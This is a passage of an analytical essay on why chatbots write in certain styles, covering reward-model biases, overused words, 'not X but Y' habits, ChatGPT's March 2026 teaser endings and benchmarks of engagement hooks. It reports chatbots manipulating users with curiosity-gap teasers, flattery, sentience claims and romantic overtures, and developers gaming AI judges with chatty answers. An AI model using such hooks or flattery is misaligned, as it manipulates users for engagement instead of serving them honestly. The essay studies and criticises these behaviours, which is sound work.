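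It is unclear why its errors took this form. About two thirds of the posts concerned relationships, so the reward model may have come to associate grievances and pleas for help with good summaries. In a test that fits this explanation, the researchers added "What should I do?" to the end of human-written summaries from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people aren't looking for advice. The smaller reward model preferred the version with the question about 66% of the time, and the larger one only about 25% of the time.

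That question is a plea rather than a teaser, but the test shows that a reward model can favour a stock closing line when the guidelines give it no reason to. It also suggests that a more capable reward model makes fewer such mistakes.

The final models wrote plainly, at least in the printed examples. One Daily Mail article, with "ROBOTS" in capitals in its headline, was about a company that hired pole-dancing robots. The largest trained model wrote that a Dutch hosting company had hired the robots to entertain technology enthusiasts at its London event. The same model had written an equally plain sentence before any summarisation training, so in this case human feedback made the summary neither more nor less sensational.

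### A formal, noun-heavy style

The summarisation models were small by today's standards and performed only one task. Researchers have since examined the style of more general models by comparing base models, which have had only pretraining, with tuned models, which have also had later stages of training.

Alex Reinhart and colleagues gave base and tuned models the first 500 words of texts written by people, asked for 500 more, and counted 66 grammatical and rhetorical features in the output. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) summarises the results: tuned models used present participial clauses two to five times as often as people did. "Put the egg in cold water, stopping the yolk from cooking" ends with one. Tuned models also used 1.5 to 2 times as many nominalisations, which are nouns made from verbs or adjectives, as in "the prevention of overcooking". Llama's base models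 imitated human text better than its tuned versions did.

*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), by Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, reports a similar result. Of the models it compares on English texts, a base version of Llama 3.1 came closest to human style overall. But the differences depended on the genre, and *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), a later paper by the same group, concludes that there is no single "AI language".

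In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), essays that people wrote with a language model had about 50% fewer pronouns than essays they wrote alone. When models revised people's drafts, they cut pronouns by 40–60% and increased adjectives by 57–90%. Even when the models were supposed to make only minimal edits, they increased adjectives by at least 40%. People who revised the same kind of draft usually changed the frequency of any word class by less than 5%.

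Most of this is the opposite of clickbait. The headlines that Chakraborty and colleagues collected addressed the reader as "you" and used contractions and short words, whereas nominalisations tend to be long and impersonal. The adjectives may be an exception, because the count doesn't separate words like "incredible" from words like "nutritional". GPT-4o also used "camaraderie" and "palpable" more than 100 times as often as people did. Those words are emotional, but they seem more typical of sentimental novels than of headlines.

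These comparisons are poorly suited to detecting teasers, because a model that continues someone else's text or edits an essay is not talking to a user and has little opportunity to hint at a tip and wait for a reply. They also can't separate the effect of preference training from that of training on written examples, and *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* compares models with people, not with base models. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) notes that little research has examined how instruction tuning and RLHF affect grammatical diversity. It compares older base models with newer tuned ones, so it can't fully separate the effect of tuning from other changes between the generations.

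### "Delve", "nuanced" and other overused words

Some overused words, especially "delve", are well-known signs of machine-written text. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested whether human feedback causes this overuse. They gave the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 to the base and tuned versions of a small Llama 3.2 model and compared the words in the continuations.

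| Word | Uses per million words, base model | Uses per million words, tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 |
| generalizability | 2.4 | 78.5 |

The tuned model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and it used all but one of them more often than the human authors had. The words in the table sound academic and cautious. But Juzek and Ward also collected 32 words that other researchers had identified as overused, including promotional ones such as "groundbreaking", "invaluable" and "pivotal". The tuned Llama model used 28 of the 32 more often than the base model did.

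Juzek and Ward then tested whether people prefer such words. They had the tuned model write hundreds of versions of each of 50 abstracts, then chose 30 pairs of similar length in which one version had many of the favoured words and the other few. They asked 400 participants in the Global South, where AI companies often hire annotators, which version they preferred. Nearly half were excluded because they failed the attention checks, worked too fast or completed too little. In the remaining 4,039 ratings, participants preferred the version with more of the favoured words 52.4% of the time.

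This result is weaker than it looks. Juzek and Ward's main test finds a clear departure from 50%, but it treats all the ratings as independent, even though each participant gave up to 20. They also fitted a model that allows for differences between participants and between pairs. It gives the same estimate, 52.4%, but the significance they report for it comes from a comparison with 0% rather than 50%. The standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 49% to 55% and includes 50%, which would mean no preference.

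Even a real preference of 52.4% would explain only part of the increase. In the idealised RLHF of the earlier example, with β at 0.1, it would multiply the odds of the favoured version by about 2.6, but the tuned Llama model used "underscore" 29 times as often as the base model. It used "nuanced" more than 80 times as often, although when the version with more favoured words contained "nuanced", participants chose it only 46.6% of the time. Juzek and Ward suggest that participants may have noticed the word and disliked it, as readers now do with "delve". Annotators a few years earlier might have felt differently about it.

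The researchers removed abstracts that contained "groundbreaking" and other well-known giveaways, so the experiment can't show whether human feedback made the most promotional words more common. The tuned Llama model had also gone through instruction tuning. Juzek and Ward consider this an unlikely cause of overused words because they know of no evidence for it, but they did not train a model with only one of the two stages.

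### "Not X but Y" and other punchy habits

Readers also complain that chatbots contrast what something is with what it isn't ("This isn't just an egg. It's a lesson in patience."), arrange points in groups of three, and write short, dramatic sentences. These habits are closer to clickbait than nominalisations are. The egg example meets the definition of clickbait tone because it exaggerates the egg's significance. However, it doesn't withhold information, since the second sentence immediately completes the first, and many "not X but Y" sentences are accurate corrections.

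*Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) takes its title from the classical name for this kind of emphatic self-correction. It suggests two main sources. Models learn the construction in pretraining, because web text contains a lot of advertising copy and motivational writing, where it is associated with high engagement. RLHF then probably does the most to make it a habit, because annotators rank answers that contain it. The paper acknowledges that this is an inference, since it compared tuned models with human writing and did not compare models before and after preference training.

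One published sentence is weak evidence against giving RLHF most of the blame. *Beyond "Just Style"*, an appendix to Lambert's textbook, includes answers from two versions of Tülu 3, one with preference training and one without. The version trained only on example answers wrote that agents are guided "not by handcrafted reward functions but by the nuanced understanding" of human trainers, so it used both the "not X but Y" contrast and the word "nuanced" before any preference training of its own. The preference-trained version's answer has looser contrasts with "rather than" and "not just", but no sentence of quite this form.

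If that sentence is typical, written examples can also spread the habit. These examples now often come from other chatbots. Milička and colleagues describe the oldest base model in their benchmark, OpenAI's davinci-002, as the last one not trained on text produced by earlier language models. If human feedback led one chatbot to use a phrase often, later models could learn to do the same by imitation, even if their own annotators were indifferent to the phrase.

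AI judges may add to the problem. Lambert reports that many developers used preference training to raise their scores on tests such as AlpacaEval, in which a language model judges the answers, without gaining as much on Chatbot Arena, where people vote. The judges tended to reward what he calls chattiness, meaning long answers with many lists, emojis and other formatting, and AlpacaEval later added a correction for length. A judge that overrates long answers could also overrate dramatic contrasts, though Lambert doesn't mention them. Developers can resist this pressure, as the team behind the open model Olmo 3 did when it chose a final version that was better at mathematics, coding and reasoning over versions that AI judges scored higher for chat.

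Models presumably learn these constructions in pretraining, since people used them long before chatbots did. Pretraining is less likely to explain the overuse, because base models generally write more like people than tuned models do, although the comparisons above mainly measured grammar and vocabulary. The other possible causes are the written examples, the annotators and the AI judges, and the evidence here does not show which matters most. Researchers could investigate this with open models such as Tülu 3, whose developers have released versions from before and after preference training. They could give both versions the same few thousand ordinary questions and count the contrasts, groups of three and teaser endings in the answers.

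## ChatGPT's teaser endings, 2025 to 2026

In March 2026, ChatGPT users complained that its answers had begun to end with teasers, and OpenAI released an update to reduce them. The company did not say what had caused them. Training on human feedback is one possible cause, but an outside researcher found no teasers when similar models ran without a system prompt, which suggests that ChatGPT's system prompt was responsible instead. That test has gaps, and the habit of ending with an offer is older than the complaints.

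### Complaints and an update

The Atlantic had described the habit in September 2025 and called it "chatbait". In the magazine's example, ChatGPT gave advice on a headache, then offered quicker and quicker cures instead of starting with the quickest.

MediaCat UK's *ChatGPT ramps up Chatbait* reports that users compared more examples on Reddit on 7 March 2026. When one user asked about a wolf cut, a shaggy, layered haircut, the answer ended by mentioning "one very specific mistake stylists make with wolf cuts" that could ruin the result, followed by eyes and scissors emojis. Another answer offered to reveal a "life changing hack" that took three minutes. Both endings create a curiosity gap, and "life changing" is probably also an exaggeration. Some users said the promised information never came or did not exist. Within two days, people had posted several guides to making ChatGPT stop.

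On 16 March, OpenAI wrote in its release notes that an update to GPT-5.3 Instant "reduces teaser-style phrasing in responses". Its examples included "You'll never believe…" and "If you want…". TechRadar's *'Its most distinguishing characteristic is its humanity' one ChatGPT user says* (2026) reports a difference by the next day. Its writer had earlier explained how to suppress the teasers.

"If you want…" also introduces many ordinary offers, such as converting a recipe to metric units. OpenAI had used the phrase in its own publicity two weeks before the update. *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), the launch page of 3 March, compares sample answers from the new model and its predecessor, GPT-5.2 Instant. Asked about the winter's biggest baseball signing, the new model ended by offering to explain why the offseason "felt quieter than expected", which it called "an interesting signal" about the sport's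 next phase. GPT-5.2 offered to examine whether the deal it had described improved competitive balance "or quietly undermines it".

Both endings hint at a conclusion without giving it, though less blatantly than the haircut answer. So two successive models produced mild teasers before the Reddit discussion.

### Possible causes

Preference training could have produced the teasers if raters liked answers that ended by offering more. OpenAI says GPT-5.3 Instant "directly reflects user feedback" on tone and conversational flow. That could mean OpenAI trained the model on user signals, or just that staff read complaints and acted on them.

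OpenAI might also have tuned the model on continued conversation, as Chai did with its companion chatbots. MediaCat UK suggests that if people in tests asked more follow-up questions after a hook, ChatGPT may have started using hooks more often. It also points to a commercial motive, since more frequent use would make ChatGPT more attractive to advertisers. It cites figures from the analyst Benedict Evans showing that 80% of users sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, or under three a day. But a motive doesn't show what OpenAI trained on, and the company's published policy rules out optimising for time on the site that does not benefit users. OpenAI did not respond to MediaCat UK's request for comment.

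A new system prompt could have had the same effect without any training. For example, an instruction to suggest an interesting next step might lead a model to write cliffhangers that nobody at OpenAI had asked for. OpenAI had used a system prompt to adjust ChatGPT's tone only weeks earlier. Its release notes for 22 January list a "Personality System Prompt Update" meant to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational.

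Human feedback could still play a part in that case. If a company tests several prompts on its users and keeps the one that gets the most replies, it selects for teasers much as it would by choosing among finished models. But the model itself would not have learned from the feedback, and a different prompt would remove the teasers.

### A test without the system prompt

A habit that a model learned in training should usually show up even without ChatGPT's instructions. Outsiders can test this through the API, which lets developers send messages directly to a model. In March 2026, a researcher about to join the AI safety organisation Apollo Research published such a test on the forum LessWrong, titled *Engagement Bait Is (Probably) A System-Prompt Phenomenon*.

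The researcher started with "How can I rake my yard?", a question that had often drawn teasers on the ChatGPT website. In 450 runs across several GPT-5 models without a system prompt, no answer contained one. The researcher then asked eight models from three companies a random selection of AlpacaEval questions, again without a system prompt, and collected 864 answers. GPT-5 mini labelled three of the answers as engagement bait, but the researcher read them and judged that none of them were.

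| Model | Answers | Engagement bait | Unrequested offers of related work | Only an answer or a clarifying question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95 | 0% | 6.3% | 91.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 135 | 0% | 6.7% | 87.4% |
| GPT-5.3 Chat | 126 | 0% | 19.0% | 78.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67 | 0% | 16.4% | 65.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33 | 0% | 18.2% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42 | 0% | 16.7% | 52.4% |
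| GPT-5.4 nano | 165 | 0% | 57.0% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 201 | 0% | 70.6% | 27.4% |

(The categories leave some answers unaccounted for, including about 31% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's.)

The researcher's other argument is about timing. The teasers seemed to appear in several models on the ChatGPT website at once and to disappear from all of them together. The yard question still produced a teaser on 16 March but not on 17 March. A shared change of instructions would explain this more easily than separate training runs that happened to go wrong at the same time. The researcher calls the claim about when the teasers began speculative, because it relies on when people posted complaints and which models they named.

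### Does the conclusion follow?

The yard question is the stronger part of the test, because researchers rarely have a prompt that is known to trigger the behaviour. If the 450 runs are typical of the models' answers to it, the true rate without a system prompt is very probably below 0.7%. The other 864 answers are weaker evidence about the model in OpenAI's note, because only 126 came from GPT-5.3 Chat, apparently the developers' version of GPT-5.3 Instant. Even if that model's true rate were just over 2%, a sample that small could contain no teasers. The researcher also reports no check for teasers that GPT-5 mini missed.

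The website and the API differ in more than the system prompt. ChatGPT can draw on a user's past conversations and settings, and the website may run a different version of a model from the one developers get. One of the launch page's sample answers from GPT-5.3 Instant, to a user who can't find love in San Francisco, includes the line "You're actually moving to New York soon", although the question doesn't mention a move. Unless the model made this up, the answer drew on earlier conversations. The decisive test would run the same version of the model with and without ChatGPT's system prompt from early March. The post shows that the teasers were absent in one setting, but it reports no run with that prompt, so it doesn't show that the prompt brings them back.

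The test may also have come too late. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4 mini in ChatGPT on 18 March, so the researcher probably collected at least some of the 864 answers after the update of 16 March. If that update also changed the model behind the API, the test could have missed a habit that existed days earlier. OpenAI's notes give a little reason to think it did not. OpenAI described the updates of 10 February and 28 May as covering ChatGPT "and the API", but its entry for 16 March does not mention the API. If the omission was deliberate, the repair applied only to ChatGPT, as a new system prompt would.

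A quick fix is weak evidence about the cause, because a company can suppress a trained behavior with an instruction. OpenAI did this in April 2025, when it used the system prompt to curb GPT-4o's flattery before restoring the older model.

The apparently simultaneous start of the complaints also has an ordinary explanation. OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant on 3 March and GPT-5.4 Thinking on 5 March, and on 11 March it moved conversations with the retired GPT-5.1 models to these newer ones. Many people therefore started using new models within about a week, and a popular Reddit discussion would have taught others what to look for. Some complaints also began before March. Of the four X posts the researcher links to as examples, one dates from 8 February, according to the time encoded in its link.

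Even if a system prompt triggered the teasers, training may have made them easy to trigger. The researcher allows for this, and the models' unrequested offers of more work make it plausible. Without a system prompt, GPT-5.4 mini made such offers in 71% of its answers and GPT-5.4 nano in 57%. An offer is not a teaser if it says plainly what the user would get ("I can also draw up a weekly schedule"). But when a model already ends most of its answers with an offer, a system prompt needs to change little to make the offers mysterious. However, both models are newer than the complaints about teasers, so they can't have caused those complaints, and GPT-5.3 Chat offered more work in only 19% of its answers.

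The test can't show where the offers came from either. Raters may have liked them, but written examples or AI judges could also have spread them. A system prompt seems the most likely cause of the sudden increase in teasers in March, because a habit strong enough to annoy so many users should have appeared at least once in 450 attempts with a question known to trigger it. I would not make a stronger claim without a statement from OpenAI.

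### Engagement hooks without a system prompt

Huang, Zhu and colleagues reported less reassuring results from EUDAIMONIA, a benchmark they first published in May 2026. They sent 26 models single messages without a system prompt and found engagement hooks in 49.3% of the answers they checked for them. Hooks also include behaviors such as excessive warmth, so a model could score badly without ever writing a teaser.

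The 49.3% is also not an estimate of everyday behaviour. The messages come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and about two thirds are rewritten versions. The researchers checked an answer for hooks only if an older model had already answered the same message with one. Most of the messages are about personal development, small talk, entertainment or spirituality, which give a chatbot more occasion to be affectionate than a question about raking a yard. *Evaluating Undesirable Dynamics In AI*, the benchmark's website, counts 228 checks for hooks on the unaltered messages, nearly a quarter of all checks on them.

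The figure depends heavily on which model judges the answers. Claude Opus 4.6 produced the 49.3%, while GPT-5.4 found hooks in 79.3% of the same answers. The lower figure is more credible because, on a small sample, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with human annotators about hooks 82.5% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 57.5%. The annotators agreed with each other 95% of the time. Of the nine measures, the one for hooks was also the most sensitive to wording. Slightly rephrasing a user's message changed the verdict in 14 of 36 comparisons.

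xAI's Grok-4.7 had the lowest rate of hooks, more than 50 percentage points below the highest. Claude Opus 4.6 used them in 36.3% of the relevant answers, or 34.1% when it could reason at length first. The table gives rates for all nine measures combined, not for hooks alone. In the last column, a model fails a check if any of its replies in a longer conversation breaks the rule, which partly explains why most of those figures are higher.

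| Model | Failed checks, opening message | Failed checks, longer conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.7 | 13.8% | 20.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.2% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 27.2% | 33.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 28.6% | 42.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 30.7% | 55.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 33.6% | 47.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.5% | 43.5% |
| GPT-4o | 39.9% | 37.5% |

OpenAI's newer models do better overall, but the combined rate doesn't measure hooks separately, and the benchmark doesn't include GPT-5.3 Instant. The benchmark therefore can't show whether hooks increased around March 2026.

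It does show that hooks in the broad sense are much older. For the longer conversations, Huang and colleagues looked for exchanges in which ChatGPT's first reply was acceptable but a later one was not. Hooks accounted for 126 of the 273 violations they confirmed in these older conversations, more than any other kind. ChatGPT's instructions at the time may have contributed to those hooks, but current models also write hooks with no instructions at all. Those must come from some stage of training, though not necessarily from human feedback.

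### What accompanies longer conversations

If OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on whether users continued the conversation, it would probably have learned whatever keeps them writing. Two studies from 2026 looked at how users respond to particular chatbot behaviours.

*What Makes a Question Curious?* (Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues, 2026) sorted the questions that assistants asked in four collections of conversations. Only 17–28% were "curiosity-oriented", meaning that they invited the user to examine a reason, an assumption or an alternative ("What else might explain this?"). Such questions have little to do with a curiosity gap, because they withhold nothing. In WildChat, the most common of the other questions included prompts to keep going, such as "Would you like me to continue?"

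The researchers then paired curiosity-oriented questions with other questions from the same family of models on the same broad topic, and compared the users' next messages. After a curiosity-oriented question, the next message was about 3 to 11 words longer in the three collections of real chatbot conversations. It was also 9.5 to 13.7 percentage points more likely to express curiosity, as judged by a language model. Users asked another question slightly more often in one collection and less often in another, so there was no consistent effect on whether they kept asking questions.

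This is some evidence that a thoughtful question gets a fuller reply than "Would you like me to continue?" But the study compares one kind of question with another, so it can't show how either compares with an answer that ends without a question. It also measures what people wrote next, not how long they stayed. Borah and colleagues call their results correlational, since people already exploring a subject may both prompt thoughtful questions and write more.

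The other study, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, covers 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Expressions of romantic interest and chatbot claims of sentience were both much more common in longer conversations, but here too, the messages could have prolonged the conversations or the long conversations could have led to the messages. All 19 users had become deeply involved, and the study has no comparison group of people who saw the same kind of message and closed the app. Flattery and agreement appeared in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages, so they can hardly distinguish the long conversations from the short ones.

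An experiment can settle whether a behaviour prolongs a conversation. The one with AI companions showed that the "one more thing" farewell kept people writing after they had said goodbye. This shows what a developer could gain by rewarding the behaviour, but not that any developer did. Training makes a behaviour more common only if the behaviour raises the reward, and the reward may have nothing to do with length. Rewarding heart reactions made Meta's chatbot say goodbye sooner, and a poorly thought-out system prompt could lengthen conversations without any reward. To find out whether OpenAI's training favoured teasers, someone would have to use the company's own reward models to score matched answers with and without them, which outsiders can't do.
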